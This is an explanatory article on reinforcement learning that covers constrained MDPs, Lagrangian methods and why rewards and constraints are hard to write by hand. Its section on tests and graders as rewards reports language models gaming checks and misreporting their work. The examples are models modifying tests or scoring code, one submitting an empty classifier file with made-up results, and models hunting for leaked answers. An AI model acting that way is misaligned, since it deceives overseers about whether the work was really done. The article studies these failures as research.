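# Reward Models and the Difficulty of Specifying Constraints by Hand in Reinforcement Learning

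## What are rewards, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical signal, called the reward, added up over time. It is used in games, robotics, data centre cooling and the fine-tuning of large language models. In every case, somebody first has to write a specification of what the agent should do and what it should avoid. The specification usually contains a reward for the task, and often some limits on how the agent may earn it. Both are hard to write correctly, so researchers often learn the reward from human demonstrations or judgements, and some have proposed learning the limits the same way.

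A driverless delivery car will serve as the example. It earns one point for each completed trip, and it must not hit anything.

### The Markov decision process

At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The car's state might include its position, speed, sensor readings and next address, and its action might be a steering angle and a throttle setting. One step later, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a new state and a reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change at will, so the car's motor and the calculation of the reward are both outside the agent.

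The agent acts by a policy, written π, where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy in use produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁ and so on. Chance enters a trajectory through the policy and through the world, because the same turn of the wheel may or may not meet a cyclist. Leaving the rewards aside, the probability of a trajectory τ of T steps is a product of both:

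$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and P gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action.

The formula relies on the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state. If hot brakes lengthen the car's stopping distance, for example, the state must include brake temperature.

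States, actions, transition probabilities P, a starting distribution, a reward function r and a discount factor γ together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\bigr]$$

The return is the sum inside the brackets, the total reward along one trajectory. E with subscript π means the average over all trajectories that π could produce, and J_r(π) stands for that average. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Discounting also keeps an endless sum finite. Where a task has a fixed end, such as a working day, designers often leave γ out.

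If a reward does not account for collisions, one remedy is to add a negative reward for them. Sutton and Barto's textbook uses negative rewards freely. For example, its can-collecting robot gains 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Sutton and Barto defend the practice with the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

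### Adding a cost and a threshold

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps collisions out of the reward. It adds a cost function c, which gives a number to undesired states or actions, and a threshold d:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,c(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,c(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,c(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\bigr]\le d$$

J_c(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, defined like the expected return but with the cost c in place of the reward r. A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, meaning that J_c(π) is at or below the threshold d. The agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected return. A task can have several costs, each with its own threshold.

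The usual reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which are all concerns in running a network. Safety became prominent later. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements, and built Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to go with it.

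One of the Safety Gym robots is a small car with two driven wheels. In one task, it earns reward for approaching and reaching a marked spot. The cost is 1 on any step in which the car does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 on every other step. Each run, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit d to 25.

That limit of 25 means little unless we know how the costs were summed. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that the limit has to be on the same scale as the summed cost. Ray and colleagues added up costs without discounting, so their limit allows unsafe behaviour on 2.5 per cent of steps. With γ at 0.99, the weights of all the steps add up to about 100 instead of 1,000, so the same limit would allow unsafe behaviour on about a quarter of steps if it were spread evenly.

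### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint allows no violation, while a soft constraint allows a limited amount on average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by the threshold d, the limit on average cost. The constraint is hard if d equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which is usually zero. Since costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if every trajectory has zero cost. If d is above that minimum, the constraint is soft, and some trajectories may have costs far above d as long as others have costs low enough to keep the average within the limit.

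An average safety cost can hide episodes with much higher costs. *Saute RL* (2022) compared methods on a Safety Gym car task. One standard method for soft constraints had a mean safety cost of 16.65 per episode during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 64. The paper's own method, which aims to keep every episode within the limit, had a mean of 0.22 and a 99th percentile of zero.

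Many requirements fall between "on average" and "never". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ones. Some limit the expected total cost, some limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and the strictest require the cost to stay within bounds at every step with probability one. Simple inequalities link a few of them. For example, the probability of at least one collision cannot exceed the expected number of collisions, so a car that averages at most 0.01 collisions per day has at most a 1 per cent chance of having any collisions in a day.

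The ordinary CMDP also measures expected cost only from the start. A policy can therefore look safe from the depot because it rarely enters a certain crowded street, even if it drives badly once it is there. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead limits the expected future cost after every history the agent could reach.

### A constraint is not a penalty

A penalty is a cost subtracted from the reward with a fixed weight, so enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car has only two policies. If it drives fast, it completes 30 trips a day and touches something, even if only a kerb, twice a day on average. If it drives carefully, it completes 20 trips a day and averages 0.1 contacts a day.

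With a penalty of w points per contact, the fast policy scores 30 − 2w and the careful one 20 − 0.1w. The careful policy scores higher once w exceeds about 5.3, so a designer who picks w = 6 gets careful driving. Suppose the operator then doubles the points per trip and leaves w at 6. Fast driving now scores 60 − 12 = 48 and careful driving 40 − 0.6 = 39.4, so the car speeds up even though nobody's view of collisions has changed.

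A constraint excludes any policy that exceeds its limit, however much reward the policy earns. If the limit d is 0.1 contacts per day, the fast policy is infeasible. Ray and colleagues separately argue that a designer can state such a limit more easily than a weight.

### The Lagrangian method

Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number. The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into that form by attaching an adjustable weight to the cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

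$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

For any given λ the term λd does not depend on the policy, so the agent in effect trains on the reward r − λc, reward minus multiplier times cost. This looks just like a penalty. What differs is that the algorithm keeps changing the weight:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

The step size η is a small positive number. When the policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive and λ rises, which increases the penalty on cost. When the cost is below d, the bracket is negative and λ falls, though never below zero. If λ settles at zero, the limit is not binding.

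We can illustrate the process with the two driving policies if we set d to 0.5 contacts per day and η to 1, and assume the agent switches immediately to whichever policy scores higher. This value of d is far too lax for a real car, but it is convenient for the example.

| Round | λ | Fast: 30 − 2λ | Careful: 20 − 0.1λ | Choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | fast | +1.5 |
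| 2 | 1.5 | 27 | 19.85 | fast | +1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 24 | 19.7 | fast | +1.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 21 | 19.55 | fast | +1.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 18 | 19.4 | careful | −0.4 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 19.44 | careful | −0.4 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 19.6 | 19.48 | fast | +1.5 |

From here λ oscillates around 5.3, and the car drives fast in roughly one round out of five. Averaged over many rounds, it makes 0.5 contacts per day, exactly the limit, and about 22 trips. These averages match the solution of the constrained problem, which is a policy that drives fast on 21 per cent of days, chosen at random. This agreement reflects a result Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. Under appropriate conditions, the constrained problem, written as a linear program, has the same best value as its dual, in which the multipliers are the unknowns.

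Yet no single round in the table is that solution. Stopping training after round 7 gives a car that breaks the limit fourfold. Real training runs swing in a similar way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the cost and the multiplier λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, because λ accumulates past violations and reacts late. Policies often violate the constraint during training. Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, makes λ also respond to the current violation and its trend. The benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) found that this reduced the swings, whereas *Saute RL* reported no significant difference even after a lot of tuning. New fixes are still appearing, including *CSPO* (2026) and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

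Even so, the multiplier method broadly works when the limit is soft. On the six Safety Gym tasks with the car, Ray and colleagues compared an agent that ignored cost with one that used a multiplier. The second agent's average excess over the cost limit was 0.4 per cent of the first's, and its reward was 37 per cent of the first's. The loss of reward depends heavily on the task. In the speed-limit tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium*, a multiplier cut cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent.

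*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tightened the Safety Gym threshold from 25 to a hard limit of 0, and the Lagrangian methods no longer reached a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. The update rule may be part of the cause, because when d is zero and costs are never negative, J_c − d cannot drop below zero, so λ can rise but never fall.

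### What "by hand" means

A person specifies a reward or constraint by hand when they choose its features, formula, weights and thresholds. For the delivery car, the features might be a completed-trip signal and a contact sensor, and the formula might be "1 if the sensor fires, otherwise 0". A weight sets how much a late parcel counts against a punctual one, and the threshold is d. The Lagrangian method relieves the designer of only one of these choices, the weight on cost. Ray and colleagues describe d as "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting fixed outside the learning process.

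Safety Gym's designers specified all its rewards and costs by hand. They wrote the bonus for moving towards the goal and decided which objects carry a cost. In the easier version of the goal task, the robot may knock over a fragile vase without penalty because the designers attached no cost to it in that version.

The alternative is to collect data from people and fit a function to it. The data might be, for example, demonstrations (recorded examples of the task done acceptably) or judgements about which of two behaviours is better. An algorithm sets the function's parameters, often the weights of a neural network, so that its output agrees with what people did or preferred. The function is called a reward model if it predicts how good a behaviour or an answer is, and a constraint model if it predicts which behaviour is forbidden or what cost it has.

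## Why is it hard to write a reward function by hand?

A reward function is easy to write by hand for some tasks. A chess program can receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The designer does not need to add anything, because the rules of chess determine the result. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from this kind of reward and beat the strongest programs of its time.

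OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average it scored 20 per cent more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

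Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the stated reward in a way its designer did not want. Clark and Amodei note that imperfect, easily measured rewards often work well. When they do fail, it can be for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Considerations left out

An agent has no incentive to account for anything its reward function omits. The delivery car's reward has no term for noise, tyre wear or frightening cyclists, so the car will cause any amount of these to make a trip slightly faster.

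*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight kinds of outcome that a driving reward should count, including fuel, obedience to the law, passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A common safety measure such as miles per collision covers only two of these, distance and collisions. The designer also has to decide whose interests count, because passengers, regulators and people who live along the route want different things. The right balance may vary by region.

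Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how omissions and other flaws in a reward affect trained agents. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy, and then scored them on the true reward it was supposed to represent. In one task, the agent sets social-distancing rules during an epidemic, in a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. The true reward accounts for public health, the economy and political consequences, but the proxy leaves out politics. Agents with larger neural networks learned to impose strict rules early, before the public could see many people falling ill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It would also have been very unpopular, but the proxy didn't penalize that.

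### Stand-ins that come apart from the goal

Sometimes the designer remembers a consideration but measures a substitute, because the real thing is hard to measure or the substitute seems equivalent. In another of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the agent controls a few cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy favours high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance, but larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road.

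An example with invented numbers shows how a reward for average speed can favor keeping cars from merging. Suppose there are 20 cars, and two of them are waiting to merge. If they merge, everyone slows to 80 km/h, so the average speed is 80 km/h. If they stay put, the other 18 drive at 100 km/h and the average rises to 90 km/h, even though two cars never arrive.

An agent can hack a proxy reward even when the proxy correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation and found it was positive in most cases, including cases where the agent went on to hack the proxy. The merging task was an exception, with a negative correlation. A correlation describes the behaviour in the sample, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that was rare or absent there.

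Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five, behaviour changed suddenly at some network size. The other four did no harm in this comparison, although one, for an Atari flying game, lowered the true reward when training went on for longer. Proxies that only gave the right considerations the wrong weights did best, with one failure in four. Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so we cannot infer from these proportions how often ordinary rewards fail. The sudden changes are more worrying, because a designer who had tested only a small network would have seen nothing wrong.

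### Weights between competing aims

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one outcome an agent will trade for another, and designers rarely work out what those trades imply. In the earlier example, a penalty of 6 points per contact was enough to produce careful driving. Suppose a trip earns its 1 point only if there is no collision, and let p be the chance of a clean trip. Driving then earns p − 6(1 − p) per trip on average, and staying parked earns 0. The two are equal when p is 6/7, so the car scores higher by driving than by staying parked even if it crashes on one trip in eight. To make driving score higher only when the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, the designer would have to set the penalty at about 100,000 points.

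Knox and colleagues applied this kind of test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading conferences and journals, and examined ten closely, usually in correspondence with the researchers. Of the nine papers with enough detail for the calculation, seven used reward functions that gave a higher total to a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes than to one that stays parked.

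Knox and colleagues then calculated, for each of the nine reward functions, the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally. Even the strictest one scored driving above parking at about 2,000 times their rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. The audit does not show that these rewards caused crashes, because most of the papers did not report results in a way that separates the effects of a bad reward from those of incomplete learning.

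One argument for a small crash penalty is that a car just starting to learn may stay parked if every crash loses it 100,000 points. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The early penalty is then a temporary teaching aid and does not reflect how bad the designer considers a crash.

### Accurate but sparse, or dense but distorted

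The most accurate reward is often sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. The delivery car could earn 1 on arrival and nothing before. But a car that starts by steering at random may never arrive, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best.

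Shaping does not have to do this. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without changing the best policy. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that scores how promising each state is, for example by its closeness to the destination. On each step from s to s′ the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode of T steps, almost everything cancels:

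$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is zero at the end of every episode, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This total is the same for every policy, so it cannot change how the policies rank. Without discounting, a boat that circles back to its starting point earns no extra reward for the loop, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

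Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they audited rewarded heuristics for good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Of the eight such papers they examined closely, none separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that it was harmless.

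In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues observed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, as they wrote reward functions. Each participant had about an hour to work with a small grid world that has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants wrote a reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

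A reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards, and 53 per cent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. A reward failed if, in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under it did worse on the task than the best policy under the simple reward.

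Most of the errors came from forgetting that rewards add up. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst, and chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

Under this reward, the best policy is never to eat. An agent that stands at the water and drinks for the whole episode collects 0.3 on nearly every step, about 60 points in all, and never risks the −1. The values look reasonable when each state is judged on its own, which is how 83 per cent of participants in Booth and colleagues' study reasoned. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate.

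In the same study, Booth and colleagues trained four standard algorithms on each of 107 rewards that participants had tried. For two of the four algorithms, the best reward was the plain rule. But the grid had at most 36 squares, which makes a sparse reward easier to reach by chance. A robot arm that has to find and lift a cup may never succeed that way.

### Tuned to the situations the designer had in mind

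Designers usually write rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and train again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92 per cent of the 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed. This process tests the reward only in the situations the designer happens to try.

Booth and colleagues could measure the effect because the positions of the food and water varied. They had asked for a reward that worked in every layout, but 83 per cent of the submitted rewards were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, and only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. A longer walk gives the agent more time to become thirsty, so a small reward for staying near the water can be enough to keep it there instead of going to the food.

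*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) argues that this kind of revision may never end for a self-driving car, because there will always be a road layout that nobody foresaw. He and Dragan's program searches for environments where the current reward is likely to go wrong and shows them to the designer early. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments more quickly. The program builds on the idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants.

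Trial and error also fits a reward to the learning algorithm used to test it. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for the grid world by how well an agent performed the task after training on each one, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Human designers had the same problem. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

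### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Perhaps a proxy could be incomplete and still harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. In one example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally, at 1 point each. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

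The robot in this example has only eight options, since it either cleans each room or does not. The main theorem covers agents that may use any policy, including those that choose at random. For these agents, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards gives every policy the same value or the two rewards rank all policies identically. A useful proxy is therefore safe in this sense only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

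The proof is short for policies that can remember a coin toss. Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and each reward gives some policies a higher expected return than others. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Let the agent toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. The expected return then rises linearly with λ under both rewards. Any other policy π therefore has the same expected return as some mixture under the first reward, say the one with λ = 0.4. If π matched a different mixture under the second reward, say λ = 0.6, the mixture at 0.5 would be better than π under the first reward and worse under the second. This contradicts the assumption, so the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, and both rewards give the same ranking of all policies. Skalse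 and colleagues use a geometric argument to extend the result to policies that cannot remember a coin toss.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, does not help. But if the permitted policies are limited to a finite list, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

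However, a reward function counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never find it. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change, though no robot will discover that policy while learning to wash up. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and report that in practice designers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. Because the theorem rules out a general guarantee, designers have to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation or use something other than a reward alone. The alternatives they list include constrained reinforcement learning.

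### Tests and graders as rewards

In programming, rewards can be based on unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare the output with the right answer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) explains that these tests are deterministic and easy to scale up, which is the main reason reinforcement learning has spread so fast in code generation. But the tests check only a sample of what the user wants, and an agent with access to a computer may also be able to reach the tests themselves. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that recent models had raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, or by obtaining an existing solution.

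*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often models take such shortcuts when an honest solution is available. It tested 13 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on multi-step data-processing and programming tasks. Exploit rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, found that the script never opened the classifier, and submitted an empty file in place of the classifier, along with made-up results.

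DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but relied far less on reinforcement learning afterwards, took shortcuts only 0.6 per cent of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to take shortcuts. However, the two models differ in everything that came after their initial training, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the comparison as only suggestive because it covers a single family of models.

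Newer models behave in similar ways. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine recent models hard programming tasks after removing every copy of the answers from their environment. Nearly all of the models still searched for them. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

More reinforcement learning may not correct the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small text-based worlds in which the agent sees a reward while the experimenters keep a hidden safety score. In several of these worlds, leading models did well on the reward but failed on safety. Further training did not fix this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a high-reward strategy before ever trying the safe one.

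When Thaman made the test environments harder to exploit, for instance by hiding the grader's files, the exploit rate fell by 88 per cent with no loss of correct solutions. So a hand-written reward can work well for a checkable task, as long as the check covers what the user wants and the agent cannot tamper with it.

### Language models that write reward code

Because trial and error is slow, researchers have used language models to automate it. The best-known early system is Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which rebuilt Eureka and 13 other methods in a common framework, describes how it works. A language model reads a description of the task and writes eight reward functions in Python. An agent trains on each one. The system keeps the reward whose agent scores best on the benchmark's own measure of success, gives the language model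 a record of how each term of that reward changed during training, and prompts it for a revision. In one run on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the best of the first eight drafts led to 89 per cent success and the worst to none.

According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, rewards from such systems typically far surpass human-written ones. The paper compared six published methods with equal training budgets, and REvolve, which evolves a population of rewards, did best overall. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, and those were simple ones such as summarising the feedback. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

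A search like Eureka's automates the work of making a reward dense enough to learn from, and the system can repeat it for each new algorithm. It also offers some protection against distorted shaping, because a reward that leads the agent to loiter by the water will get a low score, and the search discards it. But the search needs a measure of success, which in Eureka's case a person has already written. The search can't correct omissions in that measure, and it doesn't test situations that the benchmark lacks.

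A policy can score well on a hand-written reward function and still behave badly. In a small study, two of the researchers rated videos of trained agents. On a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed a robot to hop while facing backwards, and it earned a comparable reward. In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which is clearly too much force for scratching.

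RDA, a successor to Eureka, replaces the benchmark's measure with a model that can interpret images and judges the agent's behaviour from video frames. This would remove one hand-written proxy if the frames showed what matters. Human ratings of task completion from video correlated well with the benchmark for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78), but poorly for the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26). Contact force is not visible on video, and the researchers expect automated judges to have the same difficulty as the human raters.

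### A more orderly way to write a reward

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) replaces trial and error with a fixed procedure for the human designer. The designer lists the aims of the task and asks why each one matters until only basic aims remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then chooses one or more measurable outcomes for each aim. An algorithm removes redundant outcomes, using a diagram of which outcomes cause which and the cost of measuring each. The reward is a weighted sum of the remaining outcomes, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

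We infer the weights from a person's choices between pairs of hypothetical trips. Let x₁ be the minutes saved and x₂ the number of hard stops avoided. If the person would accept a trip five minutes longer to avoid one hard stop, then w₂ is at least 5w₁. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights, and the method picks questions that cut the remaining space roughly in half. The number of questions needed grows as n log κ, where n is the number of terms in the reward and κ rises with the number of outcomes and the precision required. A reward with only a few terms should therefore need fairly few questions.

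This procedure deals directly with omissions and weights, but does less about stand-ins. It assumes that every aim has a measurable substitute. Shi and Knox's example for "minimise collisions" is peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but a car could keep both low while scraping gently along a row of parked cars. The procedure also assumes that a weighted sum can express what the person prefers. It is only partly a way of writing a reward by hand, because the designer chooses the terms but the weights come from somebody's judgements about pairs of trips.

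## Is a constraint easier to write than a reward?

A designer who has listed everything that matters in a task still has to decide how much performance to give up for safety. Ray and colleagues argue for stating safety as a limit, separate from the reward, so that nobody has to make this decision by picking a weight in a reward function. They point out that safety engineers already work this way, identifying hazards and then restricting the system to avoid them.

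A constraint replaces the weight with a threshold, which could be easier to choose. But somebody still has to write the cost function, and that could be just as hard as writing a reward.

### Choosing a limit instead of a fine

If a penalty is too small, the agent learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing at all. Ray and colleagues say that no known formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty, so the designer has to find it by trial and error. With a constraint, they write in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs".

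Their illustration is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. They give no figures, so suppose that careful driving gives 8 trips and 0.01 collisions a day, while reckless driving gives 10 trips and 0.5 collisions. The designer sets the fine at 50. The car's daily earnings then depend on the pay per trip:

| Pay per trip | Careful driving | Reckless driving |
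|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 − 0.5 = 79.5 | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| 20 | 160 − 0.5 = 159.5 | 200 − 25 = 175 |

As in the earlier example of fast and careful driving, higher pay makes the car reckless even though the fine has not changed. Reckless driving adds 2 trips and 0.49 collisions a day, so to prevent it the fine must be more than about 4.1 times the pay per trip (2/0.49). That is 41 at the lower rate and 82 at the higher one. We can calculate this only because the example lists both policies and their results. A real designer has to set the weight in the reward before training agents to find out which policies are possible.

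If the operator instead sets a limit of 0.05 expected collisions a day, careful driving meets it and reckless driving breaks it at either rate of pay. The multiplier ends up near 41 or 82, depending on the rate.

However, this limit still allows the agent to drive recklessly on a fraction q of days, as long as 0.01 + 0.49q is at most 0.05. The best policy uses the whole allowance, so the car drives recklessly on about 8 per cent of days, and about four-fifths of its collisions happen on those days. An operator who wants careful driving every day has to set the limit at 0.01. At 0.005, the car can meet the limit only by staying parked on at least half of all days. Choosing a good threshold therefore also requires some knowledge of what the agent can achieve.

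The designer also has more room for error in setting the fine than the table shows. At 10 per trip, the car earns more by driving carefully than by staying parked as long as the fine is below 8,000. A fine of 500 would have produced careful driving at both rates of pay. If the range of workable weights were usually this wide, thresholds would not save designers much work.

Ray and colleagues also argue that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which further improvement brings no useful gain. A threshold marks this point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding every improvement, so a penalty of 10,000 would keep the car parked to avoid one collision in a hundred days. But under the rules that Ray and colleagues use to compare agents, any agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, so a car with 0.051 collisions a day would rank below one that never leaves the depot.

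The other argument is that a constraint can require the agent to behave safely while it learns, which a fixed penalty does not do even if it leads to safe behaviour in the end. However, the multiplier method often fails to enforce this requirement.

### Searching for the right weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard it is to find weights that work. Their interest was in computer-controlled characters for video games, and Roy and Girgis did the work as interns at the games company Ubisoft. In their test, the agent has to reach a goal in an arena. It also has to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay off lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. The reward subtracts a fixed penalty on every step that breaks one of these rules:

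$$R' = R - w_1\,\mathbf{1}[\text{not looking}] - w_2\,\mathbf{1}[\text{in lava}] - w_3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{no energy}]$$

R is the task reward, and each **1** equals one when the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of R, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

When the only rule was to look at the marker, all seven agents obeyed it, and many also did the task well. When the agent also had to avoid lava, which interferes much more with the task, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that obeyed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations worked.

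The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 and 2, and 0.25 and 1. The larger weight was 20 times the smaller in the first pair and 4 times the smaller in the second, so a designer who knew one pair could not easily have guessed the other. In the car example, by contrast, any fine between 82 and 8,000 would have worked at both rates of pay.

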